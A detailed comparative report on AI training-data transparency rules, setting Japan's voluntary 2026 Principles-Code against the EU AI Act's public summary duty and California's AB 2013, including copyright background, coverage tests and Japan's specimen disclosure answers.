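# Japan's 2026 AI intellectual property code compared with EU and California training-data transparency rules

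## The three rules and the copyright law behind them

A generative AI model produces text, images, sound, video or code after learning patterns from a very large body of existing material, called its training data. Companies collect this material with crawlers, programs that gather web pages automatically. They also download public datasets, buy licences, and add synthetic data, which a model or program has produced. Much of the material belongs to someone, and that owner usually cannot tell from the outside whether a given model learned from it. This report uses "rights holder" for anyone, such as a novelist, newspaper or game studio, who owns copyright or another intellectual property right in a work.

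Rights holders want to know what a model was trained on because they cannot license, refuse or sue over a use they cannot see. The companies and individuals who use a model worry that an output will resemble a protected work and expose them to a claim. Regulators cannot check whether a company respects copyright without some account of its sources. 内閣府's *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026), the Cabinet Office's digest of public comments, includes a complaint that creators have had to close social media accounts and delete posts to keep their work out of training. Another commenter hoped that businesses would use the disclosures when vetting AI suppliers. A third, answering companies that call disclosure pointless, said that it is a deterrent. This could hold even if nobody read the disclosures closely, since a company that must describe its sources has a reason to avoid the ones it would not like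 to describe.

Three governments now ask AI developers to describe their training data publicly. Japan does so through its Principles-Code on intellectual property and transparency ("the code"). In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers fill in a form issued by the European Commission ("the template"). California's statute, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

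| | Japan | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Principles-Code | Public summary, AI Act Article 53(1)(d) | AB 2013 |
| Legal form | Voluntary code, "comply or explain" | Binding regulation | State statute |
| Origin | Adopted 25 August 2026 | Act of 2024; template of July 2025 | Signed September 2024 |
| In effect | For companies that choose to accept it | Since 2 August 2025 for newly released models | Since 1 January 2026 |

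The EU and California adopted their rules through ordinary legislation. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no training-data transparency duty. The European Parliament added one in June 2023 that covered only copyrighted training data, and negotiators then extended it to all training content. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, enforces the duty and can seek fines. In California, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin introduced AB 2013 in January 2024 as a transparency measure, with copyright as one of several items. The AI company xAI has since challenged the law in court.

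### What copyright law lets a rights holder do with a disclosure

A company normally has to copy a work to train an AI model on it, and copyright controls copying. Japan, the EU and the United States have different rules on when a company may copy without permission, so the same statement in a disclosure can be evidence of infringement in one place but have little legal significance in another.

Japan's copyright law is the most permissive of the three. The Japanese chapter of Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), written by the Tokyo firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, explains the exception in Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act. Anyone may exploit a work "in any way" without permission, provided the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. Ordinary training qualifies because its purpose is to extract statistical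 patterns from the works. The exception still applies if the trainer is a business or passes a dataset containing the works to a third party. Rights holders cannot opt out, and the exception may apply even if the company accessed the work unlawfully.

A use can lose this protection in two ways. First, it may have an enjoyment purpose alongside the technical one, as when a developer gives an existing model extra training on certain works so that it will reproduce their creative expression. Second, the proviso to Article 30-4 withholds the exception where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances of the use. Lawyers disagree on how far the proviso reaches. Chambers expects some clarity from pending suits against the AI search company Perplexity by the Yomiuri newspaper group and, jointly, by the Asahi and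 the Nikkei.

A Japanese manga artist who learns that a model was trained on her work has therefore usually not discovered an infringement by that fact alone, but it can help her prove that the model's output infringes. If the output resembles her manga, she must also show that it derives from the manga rather than resembling it by coincidence, and the manga's presence in the training data is strong evidence of that. According to Chambers, a company that knowingly collects data from a site hosting pirated copies runs a greater risk that a court will treat the company itself as the infringer when the model's output infringes.

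Under Principle 1 of the code, a company publishes an outline of its models, training data and intellectual property safeguards, including its efforts to avoid pirate sites. Under Principle 2, it answers questions about particular web addresses from people who are in legal proceedings or preparing for them. Principle 3 provides a similar process for users who have generated something and found something similar online. Principles 2 and 3 therefore apply when a particular output or work is already in question, which is when Japanese law leaves the most room for a claim.

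EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of most text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. Under an exception in Article 4 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, anyone, including businesses, may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not expressly reserved the right. For material on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable. Many publishers use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may collect from a website. Rights holders cannot opt out of a separate exception, in Article 3, for research organisations mining for scientific purposes. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for finding and respecting Article 4 reservations, in addition to publishing the summary.

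So a European publisher reading a public summary mostly wants to know whether a company's crawler took its pages after it reserved its rights. Crawler names and collection dates help answer that, but a statement that the model was trained on "publicly available web data" is too vague to help. A publisher that never reserved its rights may learn only that the company copied its pages lawfully. Its practical remedy is then to opt out before the company trains its next model.

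American copyright law has no specific exception for data mining, so companies rely on fair use, a general defence under which a judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that gives the material a new purpose (a "transformative" use) is more likely to qualify. California cannot change these rules because copyright is federal law. AB 2013 can require developers to document their data, but federal courts decide whether the copying was lawful.

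By late 2026, US courts had not settled whether training generative models on copyrighted works is fair use. Two federal trial judges ruled on the question in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books as fair use but treated Anthropic's central library of pirated copies separately, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta based on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both rulings were limited to the records in their own cases. The US Copyright Office had already said in May 2025 that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

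The first appellate decision on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the AI company. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, the research service of Thomson Reuters. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, drawing their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points in court opinions. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, since the copies served only to train the system. The judges focused on the final product, a research tool with the same purpose as Westlaw, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's headnotes, but this did not help its case. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a detailed account of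 the opinion.

It is debatable how much this tells us about chatbots, because Ross's system generated no text and only retrieved passages from existing opinions. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, although Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending cases almost at once. The obvious place is New York, where Judge Sidney Stein has the combined suits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. The companies argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers describe unlicensed copying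 that yields competing products. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, written for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, counts eight new AI copyright cases in that month.

Because US cases depend so heavily on their facts, a disclosure there can seriously harm a company. The writers who sued Meta in 2023 drew on a passage in the company's own research paper that named one of its book datasets. Developers' lawyers are therefore likely to draft AB 2013 documentation cautiously.

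### Comply or explain

Instead of legislating, Japan's government used "comply or explain", a technique from corporate governance under which a company either follows a principle or publishes its reasons for not following it. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* credits the idea to "Stewardship Codes". Japan's own Stewardship Code, which dates from 2014 and follows a British model, sets out how institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers, should monitor the companies whose shares they hold. An investor that accepts the code says so on its website, explains any departure from the principles, and notifies the Financial Services Agency, which keeps a public list.

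The AI code copies almost all of this system. A company that accepts the code posts a declaration on its website explaining how it carries out each principle and why it leaves any out. It also sends a form to the Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office and, as a general rule, reviews the entries every year. The office publishes a list of these companies with links, but it does not review what they write or answer outsiders' questions about it.

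That leaves readers to judge the explanations, and here the analogy with investors is weaker. A pension fund can move its money if it dislikes an asset manager's explanation, but an illustrator who dislikes an AI company's explanation usually has no business to withdraw. Business customers are the closest equivalent to the pension fund, so market pressure under the code probably depends on whether they care about the explanations. Respondents to the consultation saw this weakness, and one wanted the government to keep a service off the market until its operator had given an adequate explanation. By contrast, another complained that a public list of companies would amount to compulsion in practice, and a third feared bad publicity for anyone who explained a refusal honestly.

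### How Japan wrote its code

Work on the code started in the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era, an expert panel that the Cabinet Office set up in 2023. The panel's interim report stressed licence agreements between rights holders and AI developers. A draft code followed in December 2025 and was open for public comment from 26 December to 26 January 2026. The Cabinet Office received 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies and other organisations. The total counts repeat submissions from the same person separately. Some respondents wanted binding rules with penalties. Others said the code would overburden Japanese developers, or that foreign companies would keep their best services out of Japan.

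Respondents disagreed about how the draft related to European law. One praised it for taking care to align with the EU, while another found it stricter than the AI Act. The purpose clause of the December draft, the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, named the Stewardship Code and the AI Act's measures on transparency and copyright as reference points.

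Eleven Japanese AI companies objected to this link to the EU AI Act. They filed a joint opinion in January, and in April Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at one of the companies, ABEJA, summarised it for the panel in 古川 (2026), *「生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）」に関する見解*. He wrote that the draft did not match the Act and that many comments seemed to rest on a misunderstanding about this. According to his summary, Principle 1 differed from the European duty in its purpose, its audience, the information involved and the businesses covered, while Principles 2 and 3 had no counterpart in the Act. The companies were right about Principles 2 and 3, because Article 53(1)(d) requires a provider to publish a summary but gives nobody a right to ask about a particular work.

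The secretariat had removed the reference by the time the panel met on 18 August 2026. According to the minutes, AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), it told members that it had received various comments comparing the code with the AI Act and had deleted the passage to prevent misunderstanding, given that the code is only soft law. This reason is narrower than the companies' complaint, because the secretariat did not say that the content diverged from European law. It kept both principles that have no European equivalent, as well as the request that crawlers obey robots.txt. Yosuke Okada, the founder of ABEJA and a member of the panel, pointed out that the discussion had come from the AI Act, and he expected concern now that the code no longer followed the Act.

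Other late changes mostly reassured companies. The secretariat added a statement that the code is not legally binding, and listed safety and security information alongside trade secrets (information with commercial value because its owner keeps it secret) as material that companies do not have to disclose. In a new passage, it urges people not to criticise a company immediately just because it has withheld some item. However, it removed an exception for open-source software after both businesses and rights holders questioned it. The final text also refers to further work on training-data transparency that takes account of "international alignment", so European rules may still have some influence.

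The panel approved the direction without objection and left the last edits to its chair, Toshiya Watanabe. The government adopted the code a week later, on 25 August.

The first draft was four months older than the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation, which is dated 21 April 2026. A few web pages date the draft to April, probably because of the date on that summary. The code is voluntary, according to both its text and contemporary reporting such as Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, though some web pages call it mandatory. Legislation remains possible. At the August meeting, the lawyer Atsushi Okada doubted that companies facing a dispute would answer questions voluntarily. The secretariat replied that it would watch how the code worked and consider a statute if one proved necessary.

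## Deciding whether a company or model is covered

The EU rule applies to a model, meaning the trained network itself. California's applies to a "system or service", usually the product that people use, which contains one or more models. Coverage under Japan's code depends on the business and whom it serves. A company that sells a chatbot running on someone else's model may therefore have to post documentation in California and be among the companies that Japan hopes will accept its code, but have no duty under the EU rule.

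### Japan: offering generative AI to the public

A company can work through the Japanese definitions in five questions:

1. Does the system generate text, images, programs or other content?
2. Did the company build the system, or put it into an application, product or business process? Builders are "generative AI developers", and companies that turn a system into a service are "generative AI providers". The code applies to both.
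3. Did the company offer the system or service to the public?
4. Can people in Japan use it?
5. Does one of the exclusions apply?

Japan's code covers developers regardless of size, legal form or motive, so an individual who releases an image generator for fun counts as a developer, just as a large lab does. The Cabinet Office also includes businesses without a head office in Japan if people there can use their service.

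In the Japanese text, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) defines "public" more broadly than in everyday speech, as unspecified persons or a large number of specified persons. A vendor with a fixed list of corporate customers can therefore be offering its system to the public if the list is long, though the code gives no minimum number.

The final code excludes more businesses than the first draft did. In December 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) counted anyone who offered "all or part" of a system to the public as a developer. The final text excludes contractors who only do part of the work, such as collecting data or training a model for a developer and handing over the result. It also excludes those who only integrate, test or support a service for someone else. A contractor who has in substance offered the system to the public is still covered. Businesses that do research and development without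 offering systems or services to the public are not.

Another exclusion covers systems that a company adapts using only one organisation's data and supplies only to that organisation or a limited group it names. The Cabinet Office illustrates this with three companies. Company A offers a general-purpose system to the public. Company B licenses it, adapts it to company C's internal work using C's data, and supplies the result to C. If the system generates content only from C's data, neither B nor C is a generative AI business. C remains excluded even if it lets its customers use the resulting chatbot. Corporate groups and associations can use the same exclusion if the members that supplied the data agreed to the data's use.

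The text does not settle whether the condition "only from C's data" covers everything that influences the output or just the content of the answers. A chatbot that looks up answers in a company's manuals still gets its general command of language from the data A trained it on. If that influence counts, hardly any system built on a licensed model would qualify for the exclusion, so the narrower reading makes more sense.

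Specialising in one industry, by contrast, does not exempt a company from the code. If E licenses a general-purpose system from D, adapts it for one industry and sells it to several companies there, E is a generative AI business, but it only has to answer for what it added, since D is supposed to answer for the underlying system. In *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, a set of seminar slides for the Miyake law firm, 渡邉 (2026) tells corporate lawyers that the biggest practical question about the code is whether their company falls within its definitions. He singles out IT companies and sellers of online software, which may be covered as soon as they supply an industry-specific product to outsiders.

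An industry-specific system is nevertheless outside the code if it is very unlikely to produce output that infringes anyone's rights. This exception covers systems that, with "extremely high frequency", produce either content in which nobody can directly perceive the creative expression of an existing work, or statistics, inferences and similar material for decision-making. A system trained only on data from four companies in an industry, and supplied only to those four, is also outside the code if it generates content from their data alone.

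Three members of the expert panel questioned why this exclusion should depend on serving a particular industry. According to the minutes of AI時代の知的財産権検討会, the lawyer Atsushi Okada said on 18 August 2026 that the logic was unclear. The copyright scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno argued that if harmless output justifies leaving a business out, it should also justify leaving out a business that serves everyone. Yoshiyuki Tamura, another legal scholar, raised physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. It poses little copyright risk whether or not it serves one industry, and he thought a more general version would be a welcome direction for innovation.

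The secretariat replied that it had based the exclusion on needs businesses had described, and that physical AI was currently developing industry by industry. It added that it had defined low-risk output broadly, so dropping the industry condition might narrow the code's protection too far and let companies avoid the code, contrary to its purpose. The worry about evasion is reasonable, because companies judge for themselves how often their output is harmless and nobody reviews their judgment. Still, the industry condition does not measure the risk of infringement. As written, the code excludes a model for warehouse robots but may cover an equally harmless one for robots of every kind. Tamura did not press his objection, and the condition stayed in the adopted text.

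Okada also asked what "limited circle" meant. If it meant a group too small to be "the public", he could not see how it included all of C's customers, since C might have many. The chair asked the secretariat to prepare an FAQ to address such points.

The code has no specific exclusion for open-source developers, because the secretariat deleted the one in the draft. It also has no cut-off date for older models. At the August meeting, the head of the secretariat mentioned autumn 2026 as one option for when the code would start to apply.

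### The EU: placing a general-purpose model on the market

The EU test has five questions too:

1. Is this a general-purpose AI model?
2. Has anyone placed it on the EU market?
3. Is the company its provider?
4. If the company modified someone else's model, did it change the model enough to become a provider?
5. Did the model reach the EU market before 2 August 2025?

The AI Act defines general-purpose models by their "significant generality", which companies cannot easily measure. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

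A common rule of thumb for language models shows what this means in practice:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with 70 billion parameters reaches it after about 240 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the large language models that companies sell in 2026 are far above the threshold. The Commission changed the threshold after its public consultation because several of its earlier reference examples were small research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative.

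The compute threshold is only indicative. A model below it counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and a model above it does not if it performs only a narrow set of tasks well. For example, the Commission excludes a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and a model that generates songs from text prompts. The song example matters to record labels because a company can train a large music generator on commercial recordings without having to publish a training-data summary under EU rules, although the same product would normally fall under the Japanese and Californian rules.

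A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The model can be supplied through a download, a programming interface, a mobile app or a chatbot on a website. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If a company uploads its model to an online repository, the company, not the repository, is the provider. Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it.

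Some models reach the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a Canadian developer supplies its model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into a product sold in France. The Commission regards the developer as the model's provider unless the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model in the EU. In that case, the software company becomes the provider and takes on the duties, including publishing a summary of training data it may never have seen. A business that builds on a foreign model therefore has reason to check the licence for a territorial restriction before selling in the EU.

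Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. Recital 97, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. It also excludes models used solely for research, development or prototyping before release.

Companies that modify a model rarely become providers. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company becomes one if its modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A company that becomes a provider this way has to summarise only the data it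 used for the modification.

The Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of new data takes more computing for a large model than for a small one, and it wanted to treat the two alike. It acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify. Oddly, a company could spend 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP retraining a model originally trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and publish nothing, while a company that built a small model from scratch with a thirtieth of that computing would be at the threshold for a full summary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it might one day set a different threshold, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these figures.

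Open-source developers must publish the training-data summary and keep a copyright policy because, as the Commission points out, releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. They are exempt from some other duties if their licence and release meet certain conditions and the model does not carry systemic risk. They then need not prepare technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint an EU representative.

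Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period may still apply after an update, because the Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. A company that fine-tunes its 2024 model in 2026 has therefore apparently not created a new model. A new main training run does create one, and it gets no grace period. Providers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn material where that is impossible, where information about the data no longer exists, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify these gaps in the summary.

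### California: making a system available to Californians

AB 2013 has no computing threshold and no test of versatility. Its questions are:

1. Is the product generative AI, meaning AI that can produce synthetic content such as text, images, video or audio?
2. Did the company design, code, produce or substantially modify it for use by members of the public?
3. Is it publicly available to Californians, free or for payment?
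4. Did the company release the system, or a substantial modification of it, on or after 1 January 2022?
5. Does an exemption apply?

A developer can be a person, a partnership, a corporation, or a state or local government agency. The statute's definition of "developer" excludes the developer's affiliates (broadly, the other companies in its group) and a hospital's medical staff from "members of the public" (California Legislature, 2024). As introduced, the California Legislature's *CA AB2013* instead referred to systems "for use by a third party", which would plainly have included a tool made for a single business client. Under the enacted wording, a developer that sells only to a few businesses can argue that it does not serve the public, though the argument is weaker for a product that any business can buy online.

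California's threshold for substantial modification is much easier to meet than the EU's one-third test. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it includes new versions, releases and other updates that materially change what a system does or how well it does it. The statute expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning, so a few hours of extra training on a rented computer could be enough if they give a model a new ability.

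A modifier's duty under California's *Civil Code section 3111* covers data "used by the developer to train" the system. The law firm Proskauer notes that "train" here includes testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer. Read most naturally, this means a modifier documents the data it used itself and leaves the earlier training data to the original developer, much as in Japan and the EU. AB 2013 does not state this limit outright, so a cautious modifier would link to the original developer's documentation.

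Because of the reference to 2022, the law covers systems that were already on the market when it took effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412*, which summarises existing law for a later bill, describes a duty that developers of systems released since the start of 2022 had to meet by 1 January 2026. Unlike providers in the EU, these developers had no extra time for older products. A system released in 2021 is not covered unless its developer has substantially modified it since. It is less clear whether a developer must document a system that it released in 2022 and withdrew before 2026.

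AB 2013 has three narrow exemptions. They cover systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, such as detecting intrusions or fraud; systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace; and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes that only federal bodies can use. The first two exclude any system that has another purpose, so a general chatbot that also helps security teams find software flaws is not exempt. There is no separate exemption for open-source developers, small companies or universities.

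### Four cases

| Case | Japan | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lab with a worldwide chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese firm adapting a licensed model for one industry | Yes, for what it added | Very rarely | If it is publicly available to Californians |
| Open-weight model published free | Yes | Yes, if general-purpose and released commercially | Yes |
| In-house company chatbot | Normally no | Normally no | Normally no |

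A US lab that offers its own chatbot worldwide is both a developer and a provider in Japan, because it built the system and runs the service, and people in Japan can use it. In the EU, offering the chatbot on the web counts as placing its underlying model on the market. In California, the lab needs documentation in place before each release that materially changes the product, so a lab that updates its models every few months will have to prepare it regularly.

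The lab may also have a stronger model that only its own staff use. Japan's code and AB 2013 do not cover it, because the lab has not offered it to the public. The EU position is less certain. Recital 97 excludes models still in research and development, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A lab that uses such a model only for experiments has a good argument that it does not have to publish a summary yet. Its argument is much weaker if the model writes code for products the lab sells in Europe.

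A firm in Osaka that licenses a model from an American lab, fine-tunes it on construction documents to draft reports, and sells it to builders across Japan would be in the position of E in the Cabinet Office's example. The code would therefore ask it to account for the construction documents and the other changes it made. The firm would be exempt if all the documents came from the same builders that use the product and the system generated content from those documents alone. The low-risk exclusion probably would not apply, because someone might recognise an existing work in the reports.

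If the firm sells only in Japan, the EU and California rules do not apply to it. If it expands to Europe, fine-tuning alone is unlikely to make it a provider. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule of thumb above, which is less than a five-thousandth of the threshold if training the original took 10²⁵ FLOP. The main risk is that the American lab's licence excludes the EU, which would make the firm the provider of the whole model. In California, the same fine-tuning probably counts as a substantial modification, so the firm would have to document its data if it offered the product openly to builders there.

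An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Publishing one free of charge does not take its developer outside any of the three rules. In Japan, a developer might object that it released a model and not a "system", the word used in the adopted definition. The December draft expressly included models under that word, and the final text does not. But this reading would restore the open-source exception that the secretariat removed.

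The EU rules apply only to commercial activity, but a company can meet that condition even if it gives its model away. A hobbyist or a university research group has a better case for falling outside the rules. California's AB 2013 has no such limit, so a private person who posts a model that Californians can download is a developer.

The rules differ most in how they treat people who modify a released model. For example, someone might download an open image model, train it further on a single illustrator's drawings, and post the result for anyone to use. Such training can lose the protection of Japan's copyright exception, so the illustrator would want to know about it. The Japanese code calls for an outline from the modifier, and California probably requires documentation. The EU requires nothing, because training on a few hundred drawings uses far less than a third of the computing used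 to train the original model.

**In-house company chatbots.** Most companies license these from a vendor, which is then responsible for the disclosure. In Japan, 渡邉 reads the code as excluding companies that merely use AI internally. A small doubt remains for very large employers, because the definition of "public" includes a large number of specified persons, and 50,000 employees surely qualify. The exclusion for closed groups removes that doubt only if the chatbot generates content from the company's own data alone, but many also answer general questions.

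AB 2013 does not list employees among the people who are not "members of the public", but it is hard to describe a tool that only staff can open as "publicly available to Californians". In the EU, a company that runs a licensed model is not a provider, because it has not developed a general-purpose model. A company that trained its own general-purpose model can rely on the internal-use exemption if staff use it to draft memos, but not if managers use it to screen job applicants, because screening affects the applicants' rights.

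The answers change again if the company opens the chatbot to customers. In Japan, the code still doesn't cover the company if it meets the strict condition about its own data. In California, the company may become the developer of a publicly available service, particularly if it fine-tuned the model. In the EU, a company that trained its own general-purpose model has now placed it on the market and must publish a summary of the training data, while one that licensed the model usually still doesn't have to publish anything.

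## Preparing the disclosure under Japan's code

To accept the code, a company publishes a web page with its declaration and its answers under each principle, and sends the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat a short form with the page's address. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that the secretariat began taking forms on 26 October 2026 and that five companies filed that day.

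The form has five fields: the company's name, its representative, the person handling the acceptance, that person's phone number and email address, and the web address of the disclosure. A company that uses several sites lists them all. According to the notes on the form, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) checks that the company is really in business and that the acceptance material is at the address, then adds the company to a public list that shows only its name and web address. Nobody compares the page with the code, so a company can be listed even if its disclosure gives one-word answers.

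The page must be public, so a document behind a customer login does not qualify. It can be on the company's official website or on another site that serves the same purpose. Developers of open models usually describe them in model cards, which are information sheets posted next to the download. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) digest of public comments includes a request to accept these cards. A small developer whose repository page is its only official site can probably use that page. A larger company would be safer with a corporate page that links to its model cards.

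Respondents also asked whether a company with many products could describe only the main ones. The code has no rule on this. The public list is organized by company, but Principle 1 covers each model's name and version, so a company with four models presumably needs four sets of answers, at least where the models differ.

Under the code, companies should announce any updates, but its yearly review is too infrequent for most model developers. A developer that releases a new model in January and waits until December to revise its page will describe the wrong model for most of the year, so updating the page with each release makes more sense.

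### The model, its data and the people responsible

The first part of Principle 1 covers the model, the training data, the crawlers and accountability. The code mentions a "reference form" for it, but there is no blank form. According to the August minutes of AI時代の知的財産権検討会, the secretariat regards its table of specimen answers as that form. The code also refers companies to the specimen answers to see how much detail to give. The table below condenses these answers from the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*.

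| Item | Specimen answer |
|---|---|
| Name | A name and "Ver2.1" |
| History | Release date and the date of a later fix |
| Architecture and design | "Transformer architecture"; a contract with a named company; the hardware and software needed; an open-source licence for users |
| Terms of use | A ban on unlawful uses, with a link |
| Training process | Next-word prediction on trillions of tokens, then training on human preferences |
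| Types of data | Text, images, audio, video |
| Web crawling | "Conducted" |
| Private datasets | "Obtained through license agreement" |
| Public datasets | The name of a dataset |
| Data from other sources | The name of a data provider |
| Synthetic data | Used, to strengthen safety |
| Crawlers | Purpose, and each crawler's name and start date, including third parties' crawlers |
| Accountability | Evaluation logs kept under company rules; the chief AI officer responsible |

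Most large language models use the Transformer, a neural network design, so naming it does little to distinguish one model from another. The answer about the training process is the longest, but it is a textbook description that would fit most commercial chatbots.

The answers on data are even less detailed. A newspaper that reads "Conducted" learns only that the company crawled some part of the web at some point. "Obtained through license agreement" omits the licensor and the kind and number of works. Apart from the "trillions of tokens", the specimens contain no quantities, so a reader cannot tell whether licensed material made up half of the training data or a thousandth of it.

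Some respondents complained that nobody could identify a dataset from the specimens. The complaint is fair for crawled and licensed data, but the specimens have blanks for the names of public datasets and data providers. The name of a public dataset can be the most informative entry, because outsiders can often download and search the dataset.

In the final text, the types of data include those used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents in response to a question and bases its answer on them. Newspaper publishers had asked the government to clarify that the stored collections these systems search count. The sample answer still lists only the four media types, and its English heading omits RAG. A company that runs an AI search service would do better to describe its stored collection separately, because otherwise a publisher cannot tell whether the company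 used its articles for training, for answering questions or for both.

The crawler entries are more useful in practice. A website's robots.txt file can give different crawlers different instructions, but only if the site's owner knows their names. A publisher needs those names to stay in search results while keeping its articles out of AI training. Start dates let publishers check whether a crawler was active before they blocked it. The names of third-party crawlers matter because an AI company can buy pages that someone else collected.

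Even when a crawler entry is complete, a publisher that finds the named crawler in its server logs can tell only that the company fetched its pages, not whether a model was trained on them. In the specimens, each crawler has collected "continuously" since a certain date, with no cut-off given for any particular model. Companies also discard much of what they download. At a hearing on 23 April, recorded in 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026), ABEJA's lawyer Naohiro Furukawa gave the example of a company deleting half of its downloads before training.

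Accountability is the vaguest heading. It covers how far people can trace decisions about the system afterwards, who is responsible, how the parties divide responsibility, how the company responds to stakeholders and how it documents all this. For two of these points, the specimen answer is only that the company follows its own regulations. Outsiders cannot read those regulations, so the only concrete facts are which officer is responsible and that the company keeps evaluation logs.

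A company that builds on someone else's model can write a shorter disclosure. The Osaka firm from the earlier example, which fine-tunes an American model on construction documents, would give its product's name and version, list the documents as its private data, and state that it did no crawling. The disclosure should include such negative answers because, under the Cabinet Office's commentary on the code, a company identifies whether it has relevant information for each item and the scope of that information.

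### The nine intellectual property measures

In the second part of Principle 1, a company discloses the state of its response to nine measures:

1. Adopt principles for protecting intellectual property, make clear who is responsible, review them at least once a year and publish a summary. The specimen answer links to the principles and names a department.
2. Do not infringe other people's intellectual property when using data, including in training. The specimen company has a checking process and a clause in its terms of use.
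3. Work to use crawlers that respect paywalls and machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt, publish the policy for each crawler, and give notice of changes. In the specimen, the company complies and links to its policy.
4. Keep training logs for a certain period. The specimen period is "the duration of use".
5. Work to avoid crawling pirate sites. The specimen company reviews and excludes sites when public bodies send it information, and exchanges information with rights holders' groups.
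6. Use technical means, as far as possible, to prevent infringing output. The specimen answer is that the company has a filter.
7. As far as possible, use watermarks, C2PA (a standard for attaching records of origin to a file) or similar techniques. The specimen company has both.
8. Tell users not to use output that appears to infringe someone's rights. A clause in the terms of use is enough in the specimen.
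9. Set up a contact point for rights holders, explain what a request must contain and keep records of the responses. The specimen answer is a link and a statement that the company keeps records.

The code does not make clear whether a company has to take these measures or only report on them. Furukawa told the panel that the code required both, unlike the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which companies take similar measures but don't have to publish an account of them. Read literally, Principle 1 covers only the disclosure, so a company that writes "we do not use watermarks" has complied. But the items describe things to do, and readers will expect a reason if a company has not done them, so the company should explain why.

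Only the second measure is absolute. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which represents companies across many industries, wanted to soften it to "as far as possible" because infringement is often hard to judge. It made this case at the hearing of 21 April, recorded in 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026), and also proposed that an explanation of why training falls within Article 30-4 should count as a response. The final text keeps the absolute wording but does not prevent a company from giving that explanation. The specimen for this measure may be too narrow to copy, because it describes a process for checking the rights of "other companies", whereas the measure protects everyone, including illustrators and novelists who have no company.

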